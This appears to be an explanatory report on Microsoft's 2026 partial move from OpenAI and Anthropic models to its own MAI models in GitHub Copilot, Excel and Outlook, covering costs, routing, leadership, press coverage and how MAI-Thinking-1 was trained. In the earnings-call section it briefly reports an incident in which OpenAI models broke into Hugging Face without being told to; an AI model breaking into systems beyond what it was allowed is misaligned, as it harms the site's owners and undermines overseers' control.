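# Microsoft's 2026 move from OpenAI and Anthropic models to its own MAI models in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook

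## Copilot and the models behind it

Copilot is Microsoft's family of AI assistants, which write code, draft emails, build spreadsheets and answer questions. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce new text. At first all the models came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later became a second supplier. In mid-2026 Microsoft began sending some of the work in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook to its own MAI models, named after Microsoft AI, the division that makes them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the change on July 23, after Bloomberg had reported it for Excel and Outlook on July 7.

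### The products

GitHub Copilot is an assistant for writing software. Microsoft owns GitHub, the website where a large share of the world's programmers keep their code, and sells GitHub Copilot separately from its office programs. The assistant can finish a line of code as a developer types, or take on a whole task, such as finding and fixing a bug, and return the changes for review. Individual developers subscribe to it, and companies buy it for their staff. Nadella said on the July 29 earnings call that it had 50 million users (Microsoft, 2026). This figure counts users rather than paying customers, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for the office product.

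Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and workplace messages. Companies pay for those programs through a Microsoft 365 subscription, and Copilot costs extra. Employers usually buy it, paying for one "seat" for each employee who gets it. *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (Kahn, 2026) gives the price as $30 per user per month. Nadella told investors in July that Copilot had over 30 million paid seats. NHS England was rolling it out to 505,000 clinicians and staff.

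Microsoft's 30 million paid Copilot seats are a small share of what it could sell. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company for its customers, calculated that about 7% of the more than 450 million commercial users of Microsoft 365 now had a paid Copilot licence, and put the total a quarter earlier at 20 million seats. Many employers were paying less than the full price of $30 a month per seat, because Microsoft had been giving discounts of 20 to 40%. Annual revenue from 30 million seats would therefore be below the full-price total of $10.8 billion, which is roughly 3% of the $331 billion in revenue that Microsoft reported for the year to June 2026.

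Copilot Chat is a chat assistant for work that people can use on the web and in the Copilot app without opening a document. Microsoft has also offered businesses a free version of its workplace assistant alongside the paid one, and for a time it rewarded sales staff for promoting both. Judson Althoff, who runs its commercial business, told Kahn that this was a mistake because only the paid version did what businesses wanted. Althoff also admitted that giving the consumer and business products the same name had confused people.

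In late September 2026 Microsoft relaunched Copilot as a single assistant, a change that Rubino (2026) described as a strategic reset in *The AI built for work*. According to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the new Copilot combines chat with three newer features: Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks; Autopilot, for agents that keep working in the background; and Code. It serves both home and office users and has the Office programs built in. Copilot Chat is now part of this assistant, while GitHub Copilot remains a separate product.

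No newer totals have come out, so Microsoft's own July figures are still the best available. Millward (2026) noted in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that in October Microsoft gave growth rates, such as a rise of nearly 50% in daily users over the quarter, instead of new Copilot user numbers.

### One request in Excel

Suppose a sales manager has a workbook of 5,000 orders and asks Copilot to show each region's quarterly revenue and mark any region where it fell. Here is an outline of what happens next.

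The request first goes to the harness, the software around a language model that gives it context, memory and tools and carries out its actions. The model has no direct access to the workbook, so the harness collects what is relevant, perhaps the column headings, some of the rows and the earlier conversation. The harness also adds a list of the operations that Excel allows, such as writing a formula or inserting a chart. It can draw on the company's emails and documents too, through a layer of Microsoft software called Work IQ.

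A second piece of software, the router, selects the model for each request. In Copilot, the router appears as a setting called auto mode, which Nadella said in October 2026 was used for 90% of queries. The choice matters because models differ greatly in ability and price. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was in July 2026. It can attempt almost any task but is expensive to run. A smaller model costs less and has a narrower range, but post-training can bring it closer to a frontier model's ability on particular tasks. Post-training is further training that makes a general model good at chosen tasks, which in this case might be writing Excel formulas and fixing the ones that fail.

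The selected model then processes the request. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, as opposed to training. The model processes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and produces its answer one token at a time. Each token takes a little computing time on a specialised chip. Suppliers charge for both the tokens going in and those coming out.

This first run probably produces an instruction, such as one to add up the revenue column by region and quarter, rather than a finished table. The harness carries out that instruction in the workbook and sends the result back to the model. The totals might look wrong because someone typed a few hundred of the dates as plain text. In that case, the model produces a formula to convert the dates, the harness applies it, and the calculation runs again. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed*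 describes this loop, in connection with Cowork, as planning, executing, testing and correcting. When the loop ends, the manager sees a summary table, two highlighted regions and a sentence or two of explanation.

The manager typed one request, but the model may have run five or ten times, and each run may have included much of the same background material. The request can therefore use far more tokens than the question and answer contain. A better harness can reduce the number by sending less material or needing fewer attempts.

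Microsoft can also change the model without changing anything the manager sees, because the workbook, the memory of the conversation and the list of tools all sit in the harness. Nadella told investors in July that with such a design "any given model at any given time is swappable", and that Microsoft had built both Copilot and GitHub Copilot this way. His claim is about how the software fits together, but only testing can show whether a substitute model does the job equally well.

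### Why Microsoft cares what a request costs

Ordinary office software costs its maker almost nothing extra when people use it more. An employee who opens Excel fifty times a day is no more of a burden than one who opens it once. An AI assistant is different, because every request sets off inference that somebody has to pay for. Kahn describes the resulting squeeze: the customer pays Microsoft a fixed price per user, but where Copilot uses models that Microsoft does not own, Microsoft has to pay the vendor for the tokens consumed. (The exact terms differ between OpenAI and Anthropic.)

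Microsoft can lose money on a seat, as an example with invented numbers shows. If an average request uses 50,000 tokens and the price is $2 per million tokens, the request costs 10 cents. An employee who makes ten requests on each of 20 working days then costs Microsoft $20 a month. That leaves $10 for everything else on a $30 seat, but Microsoft loses $2 on a seat discounted 40 percent to $18. If the employee doubles their use of Copilot, Microsoft loses money on both seats. A model at a fifth of the price would cut the original $20 to $4.

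A fixed-price seat is most profitable when nobody uses it, and Microsoft has fewer unused seats than it used to. Nadella said in July that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. New customers were also getting most of their staff to use Copilot within days, which had once taken months. This should help with renewals, but the extra conversations bring in no extra revenue.

The effect on Microsoft's accounts was small but visible. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said on the same call that gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product, had slipped slightly in the division that includes Office, and linked this to increased use of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Growing use of GitHub Copilot had also weighed on margins in the cloud division. Later in the July call, Hood described "model diversification" as an opportunity to improve margins. Nadella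 and Suleyman had both already named lower COGS (cost of goods sold) as a purpose of the company's own models in their March messages to staff, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*.

Microsoft still has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity that its own models run on, and in 2026 it did not have enough of them. Hood said demand for its cloud computing continued to exceed supply. This gives Microsoft a second reason to prefer a model that needs less computing, because customers of Azure, its cloud business, can rent the chips that Copilot does not need. Hood said the company quickly turned such savings into revenue.

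The other way out of the squeeze is usage-based billing, in which customers pay for the amount of AI work done, instead of or on top of a fixed price per user. GitHub Copilot moved to it in June 2026, and Hood reported that margins improved through the quarter after the change. Cowork followed in July. Its customers still need a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and pay for their use on top of it, according to Herrera (2026) in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*. Millward reported that Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default for small and midsize businesses from December 1, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Businesses can turn it off by setting the limit to zero.

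Microsoft still sells fixed-price seats, however, and Hood expected office customers to adopt the new billing more slowly than programmers had. As long as a flat monthly fee covers most everyday requests in Excel and Outlook, any saving on those requests goes first to Microsoft.

### Who supplied the models

OpenAI supplied Copilot's models from the start, and in early 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot still ran only on OpenAI's models. Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models to it in September 2025. In 2026, Microsoft's own MAI models began to take over some of the work, but Microsoft kept both OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers.

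### Who is in charge

Satya Nadella is chairman and chief executive of Microsoft. In October 2025 he handed some commercial duties to Althoff to spend more time on AI products, and he has since joined the Copilot leadership team's weekly meetings. He was still chief executive on December 2, 2026 (Arshad, 2026, *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template*).

Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, leads the work on the MAI models. He cofounded the AI laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google, and then the startup Inflection. Microsoft hired him and Inflection's technical staff in March 2024, in a deal worth $650 million. According to Kahn, Nadella wanted insurance against trouble at OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, a few months earlier and told Nadella only minutes before announcing it. Altman returned within days, but the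 episode had shown how exposed Microsoft was.

Suleyman was at first responsible for both the in-house models and the consumer version of Copilot. In March 2026 Nadella merged the consumer and business Copilot teams, and Suleyman has concentrated on models since then. Kahn wrote that Suleyman had been "stripped" of responsibility for consumer products, but Microsoft objected that Suleyman had taken an active part in the restructuring. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) still gave his title as chief executive of Microsoft AI on December 1.

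The same reorganisation put Jacob Andreou in charge of Copilot's design, product development, growth and engineering for both consumers and businesses. Andreou had joined Microsoft a year earlier, after working at the social media company Snap and the investment firm Greylock. As executive vice president for Copilot, he reports to Nadella, with a secondary reporting line to Suleyman.

Charles Lamanna runs the technical platform under Copilot and, since October, has also run Office. Lamanna went to Nadella in the summer of 2025 about customers' complaints that Copilot had too many bugs and did a poor job of automating spreadsheets and presentations, according to The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. When Rajesh Jha announced his retirement after more than 35 years at Microsoft, he and Nadella set out a plan for staff in *Microsoft announces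 Experiences + Devices leadership changes*. Under that plan, Lamanna began reporting directly to Nadella in March 2026.

This last part of the arrangement has changed the most since the summer. Ryan Roslansky, a former head of LinkedIn, was responsible for Office when the MAI models arrived in Excel and Outlook. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, reported on October 1 that Roslansky was leaving and would advise Nadella until the end of the year. The leaders of the Office and Teams products now report to Lamanna, the executive vice president for Copilot, Agents and Platform. Andreou kept the Copilot job and now also manages the chief designer of Microsoft 365.

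## What Bloomberg reported and Nadella confirmed in July 2026

The change became public through a Bloomberg report on July 7, an article by Nadella on July 23 and Microsoft's earnings call on July 29. Each covered a different set of products, and only Bloomberg gave a figure for how much work the MAI models were doing in Excel and Outlook.

### Bloomberg's report of July 7

Brody Ford of Bloomberg reported that MAI models were now completing tens of thousands of prompts a week in Excel and Outlook. Ford's source was one person familiar with the work, who spoke anonymously because the matter was internal. According to this person, the two programs had previously "relied more heavily" on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, also published the full text as *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic with own AI in some apps*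 (2026).

Ford wrote only that Microsoft was "starting to replace" its suppliers' models, and that its own still accounted for a small share of overall AI usage. It isn't clear whether "overall" meant all of Microsoft's AI use or only its use in office programs. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026) took it to mean the whole company. On either reading, most usage still ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

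Microsoft had announced seven new MAI models in June at Build, its annual developer conference, and programmers could already use MAI models in GitHub Copilot. Suleyman had also said in June that he wanted to cut what Microsoft paid Anthropic. Ford's report added that the in-house models had reached Excel and Outlook, and gave a rough idea of the scale.

Ford did not name the MAI model or the features that used it, or say how many of the prompts came from Excel and how many from Outlook. The prompts may have come from paying customers, Microsoft staff testing the models, or both.

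"Prompt" is also ambiguous. One request in Excel can set off five or ten runs of the model, as with the sales manager's workbook. If Ford's source was counting runs, 50,000 prompts would come from only 5,000 to 10,000 requests.

Ford's report relied on one anonymous source, which is weak evidence for a story of this size. Nadella later confirmed the main point, that Microsoft was using MAI models in both programs. The figure of tens of thousands still depends on Ford's source alone.

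### How much work that is

Microsoft 365 Copilot has 30 million paid seats. If "tens of thousands" of prompts a week means 50,000, the MAI models received one prompt a week for every 600 seats. At that rate, an employer with 6,000 seats would have sent them about ten prompts a week from Excel and Outlook together. The rate would be one per 1,500 seats at 20,000 prompts a week and one per 333 at 90,000.

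Seats are only a stand-in here. The better comparison would be with all the prompts that people send in Excel and Outlook, but Microsoft doesn't publish that total. It is still possible to put rough limits on the share:

| Assumed Copilot prompts per seat per week in Excel and Outlook | Total per week | Share handled by MAI models, at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One for every six seats | 5 million | 1% |
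| One | 30 million | 0.17% |
| Five | 150 million | 0.03% |

The MAI models could have handled at least 1% of the prompts only if the typical seat holder used Copilot in these two programs less than once a month, which seems low. On the July 29 call, Nadella said average weekly engagement with Copilot was on par with that of Outlook and Teams, but he was referring to all of Copilot and did not define engagement.

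The cost was small too. At the invented price of 10 cents a request used earlier, 50,000 requests a week would cost $5,000, or about $260,000 a year. Microsoft expected its cost of goods sold to be almost $30 billion in the following quarter alone. The move in Excel and Outlook was therefore closer to a trial than a change of supplier in early July.

This calculation can't be extended to later in the month, because usage may have grown a great deal in the sixteen days between Ford's report and Nadella's article. If it had doubled every week, 50,000 prompts would have become about 244,000, or one per 123 seats.

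Growth may also not have been steady, because Microsoft, not its customers, decides which model answers a request in Excel. It could move millions of requests to an MAI model overnight without customers doing anything. A number that was small on July 7 could therefore have stayed small or become very large by July 23.

The figure also doesn't cover GitHub Copilot, where Microsoft had introduced its own coding model more widely. A low volume of prompts isn't evidence about quality, because companies commonly start with a small share of traffic when they change something many people depend on, whether or not they expect the change to work.

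### Nadella's article of July 23

In his article "Frontier Diffusion & Control", published on X, Nadella asked how the benefits of the most advanced AI could reach everyone when each extra use costs its maker money. He proposed to "optimize the cost-to-outcome frontier", which means getting a good enough result for as little money as possible. This involves choosing the right model for each task and improving the context, tools and harness around it.

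State of AI's *Microsoft Is Reducing Its Dependence on Frontier Models* (2026), published the same day, lists GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook as the products where Microsoft was already using this approach, with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint next. Nadella said explicitly that OpenAI and Anthropic models would stay in the system.

He also outlined the method. Microsoft writes tests, known as evals, for each product and keeps the product independent of any one model. It then trains an MAI model against those tests until the model reaches "the right quality-cost target". One of his design rules is that test results should keep improving even after Microsoft removes any given model; otherwise, the product would depend on a supplier for its progress.

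ITPro's *We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models* quotes Nadella at length. He described "promising early results" in Microsoft's products, but also wrote, more confidently, that MAI models were now beating frontier models "in many use-cases" while using far fewer tokens.

The stronger statement is hard to assess because "many use-cases" could mean ten narrow tasks or most of what people do in Excel. A model trained against a product's own tests can also be expected to do well on them, but it may not do as well on requests the tests don't cover, which matters to anyone with an unusual spreadsheet.

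Reporters disagreed about how far the switch had gone. ITPro described internal testing and said Microsoft had "piloted" the models. State of AI wrote that Microsoft was now sending traffic to MAI "whenever MAI matches or beats the frontier alternative", which would make it standing policy across the company's products. A pilot fits better with the volume Bloomberg had reported two weeks earlier for Excel and Outlook, but the word understates the use of MAI in GitHub Copilot, where outside developers had been using an MAI model since June.

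Outlook's position is also less certain than Nadella's list suggests. Nadella grouped it with the products that already had results. *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*, published the same day by Microsoft's model division, Microsoft AI, instead names Outlook with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint as products to which the division was "currently extending" its training method.

Both accounts could be accurate. An MAI model could have been answering some Outlook prompts, as Bloomberg reported, before the division had finished training one specifically for email. If so, Outlook was at an earlier stage than Excel, and Excel's results may not have applied to it.

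The article was also part of a sales campaign. In June, Nadella had published an essay warning that the owners of a few frontier models could absorb the expertise of whole industries and keep the profits. In mid-July he argued that businesses were in effect "paying twice" for AI, because they gave their suppliers valuable knowledge as well as money.

The July 23 article's remedy was for companies to write their own tests and train models on their own work, as Microsoft had done. Microsoft sells the tools for this through Foundry, its platform for building AI software, and a service called Frontier Tuning. Nadella thus had a commercial reason, beyond the savings, to present the experiment inside Microsoft's products as a success.

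### The earnings call of July 29

Six days later, according to Microsoft's transcript, Nadella told investors that millions of developers had used a model called MAI-Code-1-Flash in GitHub Copilot. He said that they had accepted more of its code and that its median token use was 10% lower. In Excel, he said, the same model was delivering "comparable quality to GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks" at significantly lower cost.

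Nadella didn't tell investors which models he was comparing with the MAI model in GitHub Copilot. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier*, posted the same day, compares it with GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller and cheaper models in OpenAI's and Anthropic's ranges. The GitHub Copilot result therefore doesn't show an MAI model beating a frontier model.

The Excel claim involves a frontier model but covers only the most common tasks. Nadella gave no figures for quality or cost, and he did not say what share of those tasks the MAI model was handling.

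"Millions of developers" suggests a much wider rollout than tens of thousands of prompts a week. Even two million would be 4% of GitHub Copilot's 50 million users. But the figure includes anyone who had used the model since June, whether once or every day, so it can't be used to calculate the model's share of the work.

Nadella said that in Microsoft's new security system, a model called MAI-Cyber-1-Flash did 90% of the tasks and a frontier model did the rest. Microsoft AI's post from that day made a slightly weaker claim, that the division had designed the model to handle "up to 90%" of tasks. Neither Nadella nor Hood gave a similar split for Excel, Outlook or GitHub Copilot.

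Nadella was talking about resilience as well as cost when he said that "every model is substitutable", the most quoted phrase from the call. Because the harness is separate from the models, a product can keep working if one becomes unavailable.

He returned to the point when an analyst asked about model choice, and cited a recent incident in which OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, without being told to. He said a company might need several models to repair the damage done by one, and could not risk being "subject to the refusals of one model".

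"Substitutable" means that Microsoft could replace the models in a given product, not that it had. The same remarks contain evidence that it had not. Nadella stressed that developers using the MAI model still had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models, and he told analysts that there was "no reason not to" use frontier models.

### Which products came next

Nadella made the same argument in the July 23 article and on the July 29 call, but the plan to extend the approach to Copilot Chat and PowerPoint comes from the article. In his prepared remarks on the call, he did not repeat that plan or make any claim about MAI models in Outlook.

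| Product | Bloomberg, July 7 | Nadella's article, July 23 | Earnings call, July 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | MAI models available | Early results | Used by millions of developers |
| Excel | Part of the tens of thousands of weekly prompts | Early results | Quality comparable to GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks |
| Outlook | Part of the same total | Early results | No claim about MAI |
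| PowerPoint | Not mentioned | To follow | Lower costs from an image model |
| Copilot Chat | Not mentioned | To follow | No claim about MAI |

Nadella mentioned both Outlook and PowerPoint on the call, which probably adds to the confusion. He used Outlook as a benchmark for how often people use Copilot. His PowerPoint figure, a cut of up to 84% in the cost of the specialised chips, was for MAI-Image-2.5, which makes pictures. A program can use an in-house model for illustrations while a model from OpenAI or Anthropic still writes the slides, so this was not an early start on the July 23 plan.

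### How the press and investors read it

Many headlines about Bloomberg's report went further than the evidence. The Star qualified "replaces" with "in some apps", but The Decoder's headline, *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, had no such limit and implied that Microsoft intended to stop using both suppliers. The Decoder acknowledged in the article that the MAI models handled only a small fraction of requests, and two days after Bloomberg's report OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became Copilot's preferred model. It is more accurate to say that Microsoft was sending some requests to its own models and the rest to its suppliers' models.

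PYMNTS ran the most literal headline, *Microsoft Quietly Shifts Thousands of Office Prompts to In-House AI*, which included the small number. However, it attributed the story to "unnamed sources", while Ford had only one. The Next Web (2026) called the shift incremental and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most Copilot traffic. It also said Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft used MAI models where cost or "data residency" (the country in which a customer's information is kept) favoured them, but the text of Ford's report in The Star mentions only cost.

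Campus Technology saw evidence that Microsoft was moving from developing models to "large-scale cost reduction". Cost was certainly the motive, but the scale was not yet large. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Reportedly Transitioning to In-House AI Models* offered a more practical explanation: Microsoft had repeatedly acknowledged that its models were less sophisticated than the best outside models, and Excel and Outlook were sensible places to start because people's needs there are "more finite and readily understood". That description fits requests to total a column or shorten an email better than it fits the complicated financial models people also build in Excel.

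Coverage of Nadella's article focused more on strategy. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella shares MAI AI strategy* (2026) said the new models "will cut costs and power Copilot, Outlook, Excel", but didn't mention that other companies' models would also continue to power those products. ITPro had found Nadella's mid-July warnings about frontier laboratories peculiar because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were so deeply built into Microsoft's products.

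Nadella tells businesses not to depend on one supplier's model. State of AI argued that a business following this advice would depend on Microsoft instead if it kept its tests, training system and stored knowledge on Microsoft's platform. It proposed testing Microsoft the way Nadella tests the model makers, by asking whether the customer's progress would continue if Microsoft's layer were removed.

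State of AI was less demanding, arguing that the pattern in Microsoft's figures mattered more than whether each one could be independently confirmed. This gives Microsoft too much credit, because the pattern consists largely of the company's own figures. Customers deciding whether to trust Microsoft's own models with their spreadsheets need to know which figures are accurate.

Six financial analysts asked questions on the July 29 call. They showed little interest in Excel or Outlook, and none mentioned MAI by name. Karl Keirstead of UBS came closest, asking how Microsoft would benefit from a shift to open and custom models when it had so much at stake in the frontier laboratories. Hood replied that demand was growing whichever model customers chose, and that Azure could run them all efficiently. Microsoft had also just recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic, so it stood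 to profit from Anthropic's success even as it tried to reduce what it paid the company.

Microsoft's shares rose about 9% in after-hours trading that evening, to around $425, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. Microsoft had also reported quarterly revenue of $90 billion, up 18%, and growth of 43% in Azure and other cloud services, and Hood had forecast that Azure would grow by about 45% in the next quarter. The share price alone doesn't show how much the MAI models contributed to the rise.

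## How Microsoft built the MAI models

Microsoft's AI division had been releasing text models for only eleven months when Nadella told investors in July 2026 that every model could be replaced with another. The model it had put into GitHub Copilot and Excel was MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model. Microsoft has published much more about how it trained MAI-Thinking-1, a larger general model, including the data it chose to exclude.

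### From the first preview to Ignite

The division released its first text model, MAI-1-preview, and a speech model, MAI-Voice-1, on August 28, 2025. It trained the text model from start to finish on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Microsoft put the text model on LMArena, a website where the public compares models' answers, and planned to use it for some text requests in Copilot. In the same announcement, Microsoft AI promised to keep using its partners' models, so it was not yet presenting its own as a replacement for OpenAI's.

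The models Microsoft released in April 2026 handled transcription, speech and images. Its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, followed on June 2. According to the keynote transcript, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Suleyman announced seven models at Build that day. Five worked with images or sound, and the other two were MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash.

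| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| August 28, 2025 | MAI-1-preview and MAI-Voice-1 |
| April 2026 | Transcription, speech and image models |
| June 2, 2026 | Seven models at Build, including MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash |
| July 2026 | A version of MAI-Code-1-Flash for Excel; MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for security |
| October 15, 2026 | MAI-Base-2 announced, with pre-training complete |
| November 17, 2026 | Seven models at Ignite, including MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash |

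Microsoft released the November models at Ignite, its conference for business customers. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promotes them mainly on price. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026), a software directory page, Microsoft also adapted MAI Code 2 Flash into MAI Work Flash, which is used in Microsoft 365 products.

Microsoft kept MAI-Thinking-1 as its general reasoning model at Ignite, more than five months after Build. Its website still listed the model for complex problems that week.

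### Inside MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes a model with just under a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It uses only about 35 billion of them for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, some of the model's layers contain 512 small networks, or "experts", and a selector picks eight of them for each token. The model therefore needs far less computing per token than its full size suggests, although the chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory.

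The model has 78 layers and can process 256,000 tokens at once, or roughly a 600-page document. Relating every token to every earlier one in every layer would take a lot of computation at that length, so five of every six layers relate each token only to the last 512 tokens. The sixth relates it to all earlier tokens.

Microsoft chose between designs by testing them on a "ladder" of smaller models, starting at 365 million active parameters. An idea that helps a small model can stop helping at a larger size, so the team wanted to see the trend. It fitted the results of its existing design to a curve:

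L = A·C^(−α) + E

L is the model's error in predicting text and C is the cost of training it. E is the error that no amount of training would remove, while A and α set how quickly the rest of the error falls as C increases. The team could use the curve to calculate how much it would cost to train the existing design to the same error as a new one. Dividing that by the new design's training cost gave the efficiency gain, and anything above 1 was an improvement.

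Microsoft kept experts in every second layer after testing a design that put them in every layer. The better of two versions of that design would have needed about 3% fewer calculations to reach the same quality (a score of 1.03), but would have taken about 22% longer (a score of 0.82).

Training began with 30 trillion tokens of general text on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A stage called mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens, 55% of them code and 35% science and mathematics, according to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of Chinese notes on the model's technical report. A common rule of thumb, six calculations per active parameter per token, gives a total of about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations.

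The result, MAI-Base-1, could continue a piece of text but had not learned to reason through a problem. Microsoft taught it to reason by reinforcement learning, which grades a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Microsoft did not first show the model examples of good reasoning, as many laboratories do.

The team trained three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into a single model. Scores kept rising over thousands of training steps, but more and more slowly, with each doubling of the number of steps bringing roughly the same improvement.

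Microsoft AI calls its system of data, training software, graded tasks and tests a "hill-climbing machine". MAI-Thinking-1 was the first model built this way, and its scores are the best published evidence of how well the method works on a general model. Microsoft later used the same approach to train a model for Excel.

### The scores and who measured them

Microsoft's most cited result is MAI-Thinking-1's score of 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of solving problems in real software projects. The model also scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming puzzles, and 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

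Suleyman said in the keynote that Microsoft had not specifically targeted any of these benchmarks. But the team did watch some of them during reinforcement learning, and a chart in the technical report shows the model's scores on AIME 2025 and part of LiveCodeBench. Watching scores can influence decisions such as when to stop training, though it is different from training on the questions.

MAI-Thinking-1's score on the 2026 AIME is more informative than its 2025 score because the competition took place months after July 2025, which IntuitionLabs' *microsoft mai models explained* gives as the cut-off for the training data. The model scored 94.5%, 2.5 points lower than on the 2025 questions. That gap is smaller than the 3.3 points one question is worth in a 30-question competition, so there is little sign that the model had memorised the 2025 answers.

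The comparisons with rival models are weaker. Suleyman said the SWE-Bench Pro score placed the model "right alongside" Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's strongest models. But the benchmark table in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* uses scores for other models that Microsoft took from elsewhere. Results on coding tests depend partly on the harness used to run the model, so small differences between these scores mean little.

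Microsoft also cited a blind test in which independent raters working through Surge, a company that supplies human evaluators, preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft reported the result itself, and Suleyman did not say in the keynote how large the preference was. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range model, a tier below Opus.

Six days after the launch, Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) said the claims still needed neutral replication. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reported that the model was in private preview, so few outsiders could have attempted replication then.

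### What "clean data lineage" means

Data lineage is a record of where a model's training material came from. Microsoft calls MAI-Thinking-1's lineage "clean" because it controlled the sources and did not train the model on the outputs of another company's model.

According to the technical report, Microsoft processed all the material in-house and used none of the ready-made training datasets that other developers share. It left AI-generated text out of pre-training and tried to remove such text from the web pages it had collected. According to a blog summary of the report, also titled *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft's web crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which website owners can tell crawlers to stay away, and skips sites on a US government list of piracy markets.

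Suleyman described the data as "commercially licenced", and Microsoft (2026) used nearly the same words in its official account of Build. The technical report, however, describes a mixture of licensed and publicly available material, and the owner of a public web page has not necessarily agreed to let Microsoft train on it. The report is therefore a better guide than the keynote for customers worried about copyright.

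"Zero distillation" is also too broad. Distillation means training one model to imitate another by using the other's outputs. In the report, Microsoft rules out distillation from third-party models but says it used "self distillation", which relies on its own models. The model card, Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1*, also mentions training on "model-generated completions", which is consistent with the report if Microsoft's own models produced them. Some text written by rival models probably still entered the training data, because the web contains a lot of it and no filter catches everything.

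Microsoft did borrow parts of the model's design from other companies. The model breaks text into tokens with a scheme from OpenAI, which Microsoft chose because its existing tools already worked with it. The pattern of short and long look-back follows Google's Gemma 3, and part of the expert design comes from Nvidia. Using these public designs is not distillation, but it makes "from scratch" a more accurate description of the model's training than of its design.

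### Why not learn from OpenAI's models?

Microsoft had good commercial reasons not to train its MAI models on the answers of other companies' models, whatever its contract with OpenAI allows. Doing so would have been an obvious shortcut, since Microsoft already pays for access to some of the best models in the world.

One reason not to train MAI models on GPT's answers is independence. If Microsoft trained each new model this way, it would need OpenAI's next model to make its own next model. That would defeat the purpose of having a second source and break Nadella's rule that a product should keep improving after Microsoft removes any given model.

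Microsoft also wants to sell the models. It lets customers tune them on company data, and it announced at Build that developers would be able to adjust the parameters directly. AI companies commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. A dispute over whether MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on such outputs could affect every business that had built on it, and a bank's lawyers would ask about that risk before signing a contract.

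The technical report also says that imitation is quicker but produces a model that is harder to steer and less robust during long reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but Microsoft's results don't establish it. They show that a model can improve over thousands of steps without a rival's help, not that a distilled model would have done worse.

Training without distillation slowed Microsoft down and probably made MAI-Thinking-1 less capable. A distilled model starts reinforcement learning with useful behaviors that MAI-Thinking-1 had to learn by trial and error, using expensive computing. Measuring the loss would require a second model, identical except for distillation. In June, MAI-Thinking-1 matched a four-month-old rival on one coding test, a result that could reflect its lack of a teacher model, its moderate size or Microsoft's late start. Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft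 AI's approach is right time, right place* supported the strategy but described Microsoft as "playing catch-up" in general models.

### MAI-Base-2

Microsoft announced on October 15 that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, a much larger successor to MAI-Base-1. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them per token. Training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips in August and September, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

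For MAI-Base-2, Microsoft put experts in every layer, a design it had rejected as too slow for MAI-Base-1. It reorganised how the chips share the work, so they used 35% of their computing power when processing those layers, up from 24%. These and other changes, including a new method of adjusting the parameters during training, made MAI-Base-2 between 6.3 and 12.7 times as efficient as MAI-Base-1 by Microsoft's measurements. Microsoft used part of the gain to make the model bigger.

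It also calculated that MAI-Base-2 needed 4.2 to 12.3 times less computing, depending on the test, than a comparable Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, to reach similar results. Suleyman used the most favorable figure when he told staff that Microsoft had needed only a twelfth of DeepSeek's computing.

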